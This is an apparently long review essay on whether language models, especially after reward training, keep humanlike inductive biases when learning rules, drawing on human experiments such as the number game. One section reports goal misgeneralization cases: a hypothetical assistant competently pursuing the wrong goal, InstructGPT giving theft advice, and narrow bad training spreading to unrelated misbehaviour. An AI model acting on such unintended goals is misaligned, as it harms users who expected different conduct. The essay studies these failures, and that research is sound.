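# Do reward-trained language models keep humanlike inductive biases in rule learning?

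## What is an inductive bias, and where does a language model have one?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples it has seen. Both people and computer programs that learn from data have such biases. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, which psychologists have used in a classic experiment on reasoning, fits the rules "even numbers", "numbers rising by two" and "any rising sequence". If the next number is 8, all three rules still fit. If it is 10, "numbers rising by two" no longer fits. If it is 7, "any rising sequence" is the only one of the three that still fits, but other rules fit too, such as "whole numbers below 100 in any order". More examples rule out more candidates but never leave only one, so the learner's choice must depend on something other than the examples.

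In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, in words that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency" with the training examples. He argued that learners need bias because many hypotheses, or candidate rules, can agree with the same examples, so agreement alone cannot determine which to choose. A learner that accepts only the cases it has seen avoids bias but cannot predict anything new. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* cautions that although learning needs some bias, Mitchell's argument does not establish whether more bias is better. One hypothesis that fits the examples is wrong about every new case, and a learner biased toward it is arguably no better off than a learner with no bias.

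Researchers usually quantify a bias as a prior, which is the probability a learner assigns to each hypothesis before it sees the examples. Suppose a learner assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to "rising by two" and 0.0002 to "rising by two until the tenth number, then falling". If 2, 4, 6 is equally probable under both rules, the learner still considers the simpler rule a thousand times more probable after seeing the triple. Bayesian accounts of human rule choice build on this calculation. Some biases are not priors in this sense. For example, a learner may be unable to represent a certain rule, or it may try rules in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fits.

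*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner might answer "3,4 -> 5", reading the characters as consecutive numbers. Another might answer "3,4 -> 3", because a valid string probably reuses characters from the first one. Neither guess is a mistake, so the choice between them reveals the learner's inductive bias. Most experiments in this field work the same way. The researcher supplies examples that fit several rules, then presents a case where those rules give different answers.

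### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large neural network whose weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training adjusts these weights when the model makes errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that the patterns the network ends up using emerge from this process rather than being written by a programmer. Any rule the network follows must therefore come from the training examples and from what the training process favors.

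Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. All later training is called post-training. In one kind, supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, the objective is still next-token prediction, so the main change is in the data.

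In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from a second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer, or from a fixed program that checks whether, say, the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers use checkable rewards in particular to make reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. If the score depends only on the final answer, two rules that give the same answers on the training problems earn the same reward, just as two different rules can both fit the example 2, 4, 6.

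*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a modern version of the whole sequence, with data and intermediate models for every stage. The models first trained to predict text on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and then learned to handle long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer without a separate scoring model, and ended with reward training. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Those proportions are a poor guide to how much each part matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation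 when models are used.

Two details of this recipe complicate before-and-after comparisons. The middle stage of base training deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, so the Olmo 3 base model was already trained on the kind of material that post-training uses. Comparing it with the finished reasoning model also measures the combined effect of three post-training steps. Ettinger and colleagues also released variants that go straight from the base model to reward training on checkable answers, and they removed overlaps between the reward data and the earlier training text. Those variants are much better suited to isolating the effect of rewards, though they start from the same base model, with its earlier exposure to instructions and reasoning.

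### A preference in the prompt and a preference in training

A language model can learn from examples in two ways, and it can have an inductive bias in each. The first is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. If a prompt gives the triple 2, 4, 6 and asks for another that follows the same rule, the answer reflects the model's preference among rules at that moment. The second is fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A developer can fine-tune the model on thousands of triples that are all even and all rise by two, then test it on 3, 5, 7. The result reflects the inductive bias of the training process, because the network's design, its starting weights and the algorithm that adjusts them together determine which rule the model learns.

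Griffiths and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of priors. When learning changes the weights, the starting weights act like a prior. When learning happens in the prompt, the fixed weights represent a probability distribution over tasks, which the examples in the prompt narrow. Developers can shape either prior by giving a network many small learning problems in a row. In one of their illustrations, the problems involve categories of objects. If shape determines membership in every problem, the network should develop a bias toward shape, while flipping the labels on the test items should produce a bias toward color instead. The bias in the prompt thus comes from earlier training, so one can ask whether later training undoes it.

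Experiments have found the two biases to be opposite. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports tests on small transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, using artificial data. When the relevant information was in the weights, the networks generalized by rule, relying on the feature that was enough to sort the training items. When it was in the prompt, they generalized by overall resemblance to the examples, but earlier training on sequences that required rules removed this tendency. These were toy networks, and large models may not show such a clear contrast.

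Large models show a gap too, on facts instead of rules. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. One dataset described invented celebrities. The training text gave each name before its description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After plain fine-tuning on the same dataset, it scored close to zero because it always chose names it had been trained to predict. The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts were part of a larger set of related facts. The gap also shrank or vanished when the researchers prompted a model to draw inferences from the data and added those inferences to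 the fine-tuning set.

The most relevant comparison for learning from few examples gives a more mixed answer. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented small formal languages (sets of strings that a fixed grammar generates) and taught them to 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each model got the same strings either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. They then checked whether the two versions of a model found the same new strings easy or hard to predict. The two versions largely matched when given few examples, but the match weakened as the number of examples grew and the models learned the language better.

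This agreement weakly supports carrying results from one kind of learning to the other when examples are sparse. With a handful of strings, neither version has learned much, and the agreement may come mostly from the pretrained model they share. Two learners can also find the same strings hard but choose different rules when tested on a case where those rules give different answers. None of the models had been instruction-tuned, so the result is not evidence about reward training.

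Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) connect the two kinds of learning directly in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They showed models up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown mathematical function and asked for the next output. To infer the models' bias, they calculated how probable each prediction would be for an ideal learner who expected smooth functions, and for others who expected progressively rougher ones. On functions of a single input, the predictions of Qwen-3 models best fitted the learner who expected the roughest functions, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones. The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, either by supervised fine-tuning or by rewarding predictions for being close to the true value. Both kinds of training shifted the model's in-prompt predictions toward those of a learner who expects smooth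 functions.

The shift after training is better evidence than the models' starting preference. Akata and colleagues found that their measure is biased toward rough functions, so even an ideal learner that expects smooth functions scores as though it expected rough ones. Correcting for this made some of the models' predictions look smoother, but a preference for less predictable functions remained. With three or four inputs, the apparent preference flipped to smooth functions without any extra training. Part of the shift may also be a general improvement in prediction, since the trained models' errors fell too. One difference between the two training methods appeared on rough functions, which neither had used. The supervised version often fitted the ideal learners' expectations less well than the starting model did, while the reward-trained version fitted them better.

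Training can change the bias that a model shows in a prompt, and the direction of the change depends on what the training contained. Still, a study of the bias a model shows in a prompt is not automatically evidence about the bias it shows in training, or vice versa. A model that picks humanlike rules from a few examples in a prompt may learn a quite different rule when a developer trains it on examples with the same ambiguity.

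### When the learner picks the other rule

The rule a designer wants a model to learn is the intended rule, and any other rule that fits the same training examples is an unintended one. A model misgeneralizes when it behaves competently on new cases but follows an unintended rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. An AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always meets friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice prefers" fit every example equally well. When a pandemic starts, Alice wants video calls, but the assistant goes on competently booking restaurants.

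The word "competent" excludes a model that stops behaving sensibly. Shah and colleagues also separate their cases from those in which the designer rewarded the wrong behavior and the model learned it. In Alice's case the feedback was all correct, but there was too little of it to tell the two rules apart. Which rule the model learns then depends on its inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of the weights.

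With language models, that distinction can be hard to make. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, so the rule "give an informative answer" fit the data as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and some may have preferred this kind of answer. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

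Game-playing agents provide clearer examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring color over shape even though the reward had not favored either.

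A model can make the same kind of error when it learns from a prompt, with no change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to reply "What's 6?" It had learned something like "ask at least one question first", even though the prompt also included an instruction to give the expression's value once all variables were known.

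Researchers constructed many of these cases deliberately, so the cases show that misgeneralization happens but give little evidence of how often. They also don't measure people's expectations. The 89% figure records which way the agent went, not whether people would have expected it to go for the gem. A more recent finding suggests that surprises also occur outside toy settings. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Nature Asia summarized, found that training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. How the behavior spreads is still unclear.

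Two open questions are whether humanlike inductive biases survive reward training and whether a model's departures from them predict failures that people do not expect. A departure might not lead to such failures if users quickly learn to anticipate it. A model with humanlike preferences could also still learn a rule its designer never intended, since people misread one another's examples too. Few studies test either question directly, and most of the available studies measure the bias or the failure, but rarely both in the same model.

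## How do people choose a rule from a few examples?

Much of what psychologists know about human rule choice comes from a guessing game in which a computer program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum describes giving the game to eight people in the late 1990s. They saw either one example or four, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

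After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resemble 16 in some way. For instance, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two nearly 1 and everything else nearly 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three steps beyond the largest or smallest. The examples did not logically require any of these patterns. "Even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 32" all fit 16, 8, 2 and 64 too.

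### One calculation for rules and resemblance

Psychologists often treat following a rule and judging by resemblance as two separate mental processes. Tenenbaum argued that one Bayesian calculation produces both.

His model starts with 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers that the program might accept. Of these, 5,050 are intervals such as "15 to 24". The other 33 are mathematical: odd numbers, even numbers, squares, cubes, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers ending in the same digit. The prior gives half of the total probability to the mathematical rules, in equal shares. The other half goes to the intervals, and those about ten numbers long get the most. On average, a mathematical rule starts out about 150 times as probable as an interval. "Powers of two except 32" is not on the list, so its prior is zero.

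The next ingredient is the likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if a given hypothesis were true. The model assumes that the examples are random draws from the numbers the rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| numbers, each draw has a 1/|h| chance of producing any particular one of them, so the likelihood of n examples is 1/|h|^n. A rule that leaves out any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the examples:

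P(h | examples) = [P(h) × 1/|h|^n] ÷ [the sum of the same product over all hypotheses that fit]

The model then computes the probability that 32 belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include 32, rather than choosing a single hypothesis.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn at random from an unknown rule, and considers only two rules, "powers of two" and "even numbers". Up to 100, there are six powers of two, counting from 2, and fifty even numbers. The first example, 16, had a one-in-six chance of being drawn under "powers of two" and a one-in-fifty chance under "even numbers", so it favors "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Each further example multiplies the odds by the same factor, so after four examples they are about 4,800 to 1, even though all four numbers also fit "even numbers". This is called the size principle. Among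 rules that fit all the examples, the one that covers fewer cases gains support with each further random draw.

| Examples seen | Odds from the examples, powers of two against even numbers | Chance that 10 belongs if both rules start equal | Chance that 10 belongs if "even numbers" starts 100 times as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 92% |
| 2 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% | 59% |
| 3 | 579 to 1 | 0.2% | 15% |
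| 4 | 4,823 to 1 | 0.02% | 2% |

The last column describes a learner who strongly expects even numbers. This learner still favors that rule after two examples but switches to the other rule after the third. Two people with quite different priors can therefore agree after four examples, so experiments with only one or two examples reveal more about a learner's prior.

The size principle must be balanced by a prior. The smallest set that fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 contains only those four numbers, and the likelihood favors it over "powers of two" by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) points out that a learner who gave every possible set the same prior would always choose the set containing only the examples, and so never generalize.

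The same arithmetic explains the gradual slope after the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. The smallest interval that contains them, 16 to 23, covers eight numbers, and 15 to 24 covers ten. Four examples favor the smaller interval by only about 2.4 to 1, so dozens of overlapping intervals keep some probability. A number just outside the examples falls within many of these intervals and a distant number within few, so adding up the posteriors of the intervals that contain each number produces a slope. When one small rule is much more probable than the others, the same sum produces a sharp edge.

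Tenenbaum tested parts of the model by removing them. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings. Without the size principle, it accounted for 74%, doing well after one example but failing to sharpen its predictions as examples accumulated. A version that kept the size principle but always used the smallest fitting rule accounted for 47%, because it generalized far too little after a single example. The full model fit well, but the data came from eight people, and the model had two adjustable parameters and a list of hypotheses that Tenenbaum chose.

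A larger dataset gives less support to the size principle. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared similar models with yes-or-no judgments that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi had collected on 255 sets of one to four examples. The score runs from 0, for a perfect match with people, to 1. The standard model scored 0.36, and the version without the size principle did slightly better, at 0.33. A version that used only the single best hypothesis scored 0.60, and one that ignored the prior scored 0.66. When Bazigaran and Sohn let the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules vary, a share of 0.9 instead of one half fit people's answers best, and the score improved to 0.30.

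So the evidence here is firmer for people's prior and their hedging between hypotheses than for their use of the size principle. The materials may partly explain this, because many of the sets came from rules missing from the model's list, such as "two to the power n, plus one", so the principle had no correct small rule to favor. Averaging across people can also look like hedging. If half of the players settle on "even numbers" and half on "multiples of six", the average looks like one person weighing both. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Tenenbaum's players rated probabilities individually and all of them showed much the same slope after 16, 23, 19 and 20.

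### Suspicious coincidences

Word learning provides better evidence for the size principle. Xu and Tenenbaum told 22 adults that a puppet who spoke another language wanted help picking out objects. The adults saw a photograph of, say, a Dalmatian, learned that it was a "fep", and chose the other feps from 24 pictures. Other trials used peppers and trucks. After one example, they extended the word to the rest of the everyday category (here, other kinds of dog) 76% of the time. After three Dalmatians, they did so only 16% of the time.

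The two extra Dalmatians don't rule out any meanings, since every meaning that fits one Dalmatian also fits three. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for three randomly chosen feps all to be Dalmatians. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, people extended the word to other dogs 91% of the time and to other animals only 4% of the time. When the examples were three different animals, people extended the word to other animals 87% of the time.

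Three- and four-year-olds showed the same narrowing. In the better-controlled of two experiments with children, they extended the word to the everyday category 40% of the time after one example and 6% after three from a narrower category. The experimenter named the single toy three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. This counts against the idea that children only track how often a word goes with certain features. After one example, children were much less willing than adults to extend the word from a Dalmatian to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults acquire this habit from long experience of how people use words, which would mean that part of the adult prior is learned.

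The coincidence is suspicious only if the examples were drawn from the rule, which researchers call strong sampling. Suppose instead that a player picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 without knowing the rule, and the program accepts all four. This is weak sampling. All four acceptances were certain under either "powers of two" or "even numbers", so the likelihood is 1 for each rule instead of 1/|h|^n, and the odds between them stay the same however many such numbers the player tries. A sensible learner should narrow its guess under strong sampling but not under weak sampling, even when the examples are identical.

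People seem to make this distinction, but less sharply than early results suggested. In a second study from 2007, the same two psychologists gave learners three examples of a word, chosen either by a knowledgeable teacher or by the learners themselves. Learners generalized more narrowly from the teacher's examples, by about 1.5 standard deviations. That estimate came from 14 adults, and its margin of error extended from almost zero to about 3. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Their pooled results showed the effect, but it was much smaller than in the original. In their first attempt, with 195 people after exclusions, it was 0.17 standard deviations and not distinguishable from zero.

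Spencer, Perone and colleagues also challenged the narrowing after three Dalmatians, which they found only when people saw the three examples side by side. In one version that showed the examples one after another, the effect reversed. They attribute the narrowing to ordinary attention, memory and visual comparison. On their account, seeing three Dalmatians together makes the spots easy to notice, so people don't need to reason about how the examples were sampled.

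In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out why the two teams disagreed. They reproduced both results and found that the difference depended on the order of the trials. Whether people saw the examples together or in sequence had no reliable effect. When the single-example trials came first, the narrowing was more than one standard deviation in every experiment with that order. When the three-example trials came first, it vanished or slightly reversed, because people then generalized narrowly from a single example too. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who had just seen three Dalmatians did not treat the next lone Dalmatian as the only example they had.

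That keeps the effect credible but makes it a weaker benchmark. A comparison between people and a language model has to use the same questions in the same order. If the model gets each question in a fresh prompt, it has no access to the earlier ones, so its answers aren't directly comparable to those of a person who remembers the previous twelve.

### A preference for short rules

The number game's model favors simple rules because Tenenbaum put them on the list. Other experiments have tried to measure the preference directly. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in shape, color and size, with two options for each. Participants guessed the group of one object at a time and learned whether they were right. There are six basic ways to make such a split:

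- In Type I, one feature decides, such as "yellow".
- In Type II, two features decide jointly, such as "yellow triangles and blue circles".
- Types III, IV and V are one-feature rules with one or two exceptions.
- In Type VI, changing any single feature of an object moves it to the other group, so there is no shortcut and learners more or less have to memorize all eight.

Type I is the easiest to learn and Type VI the hardest. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) describe Types II to V as about equally hard. Many accounts rank Type II as easier than Types III to V, but its position is less certain than those of Types I and VI.

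In 2000 Jacob Feldman proposed that this order follows Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that picks out the group. On this account, the harder a group is to compress, the harder it is to learn. The formula can use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times features appear in it. "Yellow" has length 1, and "(yellow and triangle) or (not yellow and not triangle)" has length 4. The shortest formulas for Types III to V have lengths of about 4 to 6, and the shortest for Type VI has length 10.

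This is indirect evidence about inductive bias. By the end of the task, participants have seen all eight objects, so only one grouping still fits. The experiment measures how quickly people reach that rule. Earlier objects do not stay on the screen, so participants have to remember them, and a slow learner may have a low prior for the rule, a poor memory, or both.

Noah Goodman and colleagues built the preference for short formulas into a Bayesian learner in their Rational Rules model. A grammar generates candidate rules through a series of random choices, such as whether to stop at "yellow" or go on to "yellow and...". Each choice has a probability below one, so every extra piece makes a rule less probable. If each choice were a coin flip, a rule that needed three more choices than another would have an eighth of its prior probability. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026),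 a survey of such models, relates the idea to Occam's razor and to minimum description length, which favors the shortest program that explains the data. Psychologists call these language-of-thought models because they treat concepts as expressions in an inner language. A rule's length depends on that language's vocabulary, so Type II becomes much shorter if the language has a single symbol for "exactly one of the two".

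Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman used this dependence to ask which vocabulary people have. Their experiment, according to Ellis's *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), covered 112 rules and 1,596 participants. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw one to five shapes, guessed which were "wudsy", and then learned the answer. Earlier rounds stayed in view. Some rules depended only on an object's own features, such as "blue or a circle", while others also depended on the rest of the set, such as "the largest blue object". The researchers compared 21 Bayesian models with different vocabularies. The most successful one could express simple logic, relations like "same shape", and quantifiers like "for all" and "there exists".

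People found the task difficult. Lake and colleagues report that, across the 108 rules they analyzed, participants labeled 78% of the objects correctly, compared with the 56% they would have scored by always answering "no". The best of the 21 models had to treat about half of the labels as random noise to fit, so it may leave out much of how people learn rules even if it is the best description available.

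To find what such models leave out, Lake and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate a Bayesian model, then trained it further on people's answers. The changes in the network show where people depart from the Bayesian model. In the number game, the tuned network's correlation with human judgments on new example sets was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. Given the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. People mostly miss the "multiples of 6" rule or find it uncompelling, and the tuned network assigns "even numbers" a probability of 0.46.

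The changes ran in the same direction on the other tasks. On the "wudsy" rules, the hypotheses that best described the tuned network used 2.2 fewer operations on average. Some people learning "the largest blue object" accepted blue objects that were not the largest, as if they were still partly following the rule "blue". In a version of Shepard's task, the network shifted toward single-feature rules after the first block of trials. In all three tasks, people favor simple rules more strongly than models that already have a prior for simplicity. However, the method can only describe the change in terms of the original model's hypotheses, so it would miss any rule not included among them.

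After seeing the examples 8, 80 and 48, people made judgments that partly matched the rule "numbers ending in 8", although 80 does not end in 8. They also tended to accept all the numbers in the eighties. The standard model gives such rules zero probability because it discards any rule that fails on one example. Strictly speaking, an inductive bias is a preference among rules that fit every example. People also consider rules that fit most of the examples, which a comparison that scores only consistent rules will miss.

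A fourth task shows the mistakes people make when they learn several rules at once. Participants studied 14 instructions made of invented words, each paired with a row of colored circles, and then produced the circles for ten new instructions. About 81% of the answers from 23 people followed the intended rules. In 24% of the errors, people treated every word as standing for exactly one circle, even though some words were operations on their neighbors. Another common error was to keep the circles in the order of the words when the rule reversed them. Both errors are reasonable guesses about how an unfamiliar language might work.

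### Straight lines and smooth curves

Some rules link one quantity to another, such as a drug's dose to the size of its effect. In function-learning experiments, people see pairs of values, often shown as the lengths of two bars, and then predict the second value when given a new first value. They learn rising straight lines most easily. Falling lines take longer, and curves that change direction take longer still. When people predict beyond the range they have seen, they tend to continue in roughly a straight line.

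Iterated learning is one way to measure this preference. One person learns from some pairs and makes predictions, which become the next person's training pairs, and so on down a chain. If all the learners are Bayesian, share a prior, and answer by drawing one hypothesis at random from their posterior, the starting data gradually stop affecting the answers. In the long run, the chain produces each function with roughly its prior probability. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran such chains in 2007, starting them from rising lines, falling lines, U-shaped curves and random pairs. Within nine learners, most chains had reached a straight line, usually a rising one.

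Inferring the prior from that result depends on assumptions about how learners choose a function. Learners who always choose the most probable function, instead of drawing one at random, would produce straight lines more often than their prior warrants. Still, people clearly lean toward straight lines, which agrees with the function-learning results. This preference is also the human benchmark for Akata and colleagues' finding that Qwen-3 models' predictions best fit an expectation of rough functions.

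### What the standard account leaves out

People don't check 5,083 hypotheses before deciding whether 32 belongs with 16 and 8, so Ellis built a model that considers far fewer. A language model proposes rules in English based on the example numbers, and a Bayesian calculation then weighs each rule by its prior and by the size principle. With 50 to 100 proposals, Ellis's model closely matched the average judgments of Tenenbaum's eight players. Ellis suggests that a single person might need only a couple of dozen. The fit was poor when the rules were proposed at random, without using the examples. Writing the rules in Python instead of English also made the fit much worse.

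In Tenenbaum's model, the human bias is in the prior. If people consider only some of the possible rules, much of the bias may instead come from which ones they think of. Someone who never thinks of "multiples of 6" after seeing 66 and 78 behaves like someone who thinks of it and finds it improbable. A hint would distinguish the two, since it should help the first person much more. Ellis's model cannot show how much of people's bias comes from each source, because its proposed rules come from a system trained on human writing and the prior in its best version was tuned to human judgments.

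Exemplar models use no rules. They store the examples and judge a new case by adding up its similarity to each of them. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the leading exemplar models of categorization with Bayesian models of generalization. The two kinds of model can make different predictions as the number of examples grows. In a simple exemplar model, each extra Dalmatian adds a little to a terrier's total similarity, so the terrier becomes a better candidate for "fep", whereas under the size principle it becomes a worse one. The word-learning results favor the size principle, but an exemplar model could also produce narrowing if it shifted attention toward the features the examples share, which is close to the explanation Spencer and colleagues prefer.

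People also differ in how they choose rules. Lewis and Frank cite work by Danielle Navarro and colleagues that found large differences in how strongly individuals assume that examples are drawn at random from those that fit the rule. In the version of Shepard's task that Lake and colleagues analyzed, adults aged 18 to 21 got 79% of the answers right, while adults over 60 got 66%. The younger group also seemed to move toward single-feature rules more strongly after the first block. Because these differences are so large, "the human prior" is shorthand for an average, and a fair test would measure whether a language model falls within the range of individual people.

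The samples are narrow, too. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, and most of the children were middle-class and White, from around Boston. Lewis and Frank recruited most of their participants through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The preferred rule can also depend on what people already know. Someone has to have learned about powers to think of "powers of two", and has to distinguish breeds of dog to notice the coincidence in seeing three Dalmatians. None of these experiments compares people from different cultures or with different amounts of schooling, so we can't tell from them how much of the preference is common to all people. How a task is framed probably matters too. If players were told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 were the ages of people at a bus stop, few would conclude that the next person's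 age must be a power of two.

### Human signatures to look for in a model

A comparison with language models can use the following patterns, which run roughly from the best supported to the least:

- *Narrowing.* Three narrow examples should produce much less generalization to the wider category than one does. Adults went from 76% to 16% and preschoolers from 40% to 6%, with the single-example questions first or in a separate group.
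- *Sharp edges and slopes from the same learner.* Ratings should be close to all-or-none after 16, 8, 2 and 64, and should fade with distance after 16, 23, 19 and 20. After a single number they should spread over both kinds of neighbor.
- *Order of difficulty.* One-feature rules should be the easiest of Shepard's six types and Type VI the hardest, with the same number of training examples for each.
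- *The pull of the simpler rule.* Errors should lean toward "blue" when the rule is "the largest blue object", and toward "even numbers" after 66 and 78.
- *Straight lines.* Predictions beyond the observed range should continue roughly in a line, and chains of learners should drift toward rising lines.
- *Attention to who chose the examples.* Generalization should be narrower when a teacher picked them than when the learner did. The human effect is small, so a model that lacks it is not clearly unlike people.

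## Do language models choose the same rules from examples in a prompt?

Studies of this question seem to disagree. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, argue that language models learn logical rules much as people do. Bazigaran and Sohn tested a model on the number game and report that it differs fundamentally from people. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, find that language models behave little like people when given a plain prompt, but much more like them when given a richer one.

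Part of the explanation is that the studies use different standards to compare models with people. Matching accuracy means getting about as many answers right as people do. Matching answers means accepting and rejecting the same cases, mistakes included. Matching stated rules means giving the same rule when asked. A model can meet one standard and fail another. If a model mislabels large blue circles and a person mislabels small green triangles, both may score 90%, but they have learned different things. And if every object is a circle, a triangle or a rectangle, "not a circle" and "a triangle or a rectangle" pick out the same objects, so two learners with these rules would give the same answers until a new shape appeared.

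### Accuracy on logical rules

Loo and colleagues gave ten models the 112 "wudsy" rules that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman had tested on people. They described each shape in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". As in the human experiment, each rule came with 25 small groups of objects, about 75 objects in all, and the learner saw the correct labels for each group before moving to the next. Thirty-four of the rules are propositional, meaning they combine an object's own features with words like "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 can also depend on the rest of the group, as in "the only blue object".

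The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners have seen the most examples. Unlike base models, chat models have had post-training for conversation.

| Learner | Type | Propositional rules | Rules about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | chat | 99% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | chat | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | chat | 86% | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | chat | 83% | 67% |
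| Gemma 7B | base | 97% | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B | base | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | base | 89% | 76% |
| Gemma 2B | base | 81% | 75% |

The other two models, both versions of GPT-2 from 2019, could fit only 14 groups in a prompt and did much worse than people on propositional rules. The best models did about as well as people. GPT-4 scored in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules and Gemma 7B on 12.5%, compared with about 18% for a randomly chosen person.

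The comparison slightly favors the base models, which labeled one object at a time and saw the correct label before moving on. People and the chat models labeled a whole group before getting any feedback. Seeing each label right away helps most with rules about the group. For example, if the rule is "the only blue object" and the first label shows that the first object fits, none of the others can.

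The same problem affects the table's comparison of Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 70B Chat, which are the same model before and after post-training. The base version was right more often over all the rules (79% against 72%), but it also had more informative feedback, so the difference isn't clear evidence that post-training damaged rule learning. Even with identical feedback, the comparison would only show the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reward training, since Llama 2 Chat had both.

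Accuracy also depends on the prompt and the exact version of a model. Ellis had earlier found that GPT-4 was much less accurate than people on these rules, using a different prompt. When Loo and colleagues retested the same named version of GPT-4 in March 2025, its accuracy on rules about the group had dropped from 74% to 69%. They attribute the drop to unannounced changes to the model, although they had also changed the instructions slightly.

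### The same mistakes

Loo and colleagues compared the proportion of people who called each object wudsy with the probability a model gave to "true" for that object. In the March 2025 run, GPT-4's probabilities explained about 48% of the variation in people's answers, and Gemma 7B's explained roughly as much, even though both models' accuracy was close to people's.

Researchers fit the settings of Bayesian models of this task to human data, so Loo and colleagues did the same with Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned about 2% of its weights on people's answers to one set of object lists, then tested it on different lists for the same rules. After fine-tuning, Gemma explained 85% of the variation, more than the best Bayesian model they compared it with. Ellis's combination of a language model and a Bayesian calculation had explained 81% over the first 15 of the 25 groups.

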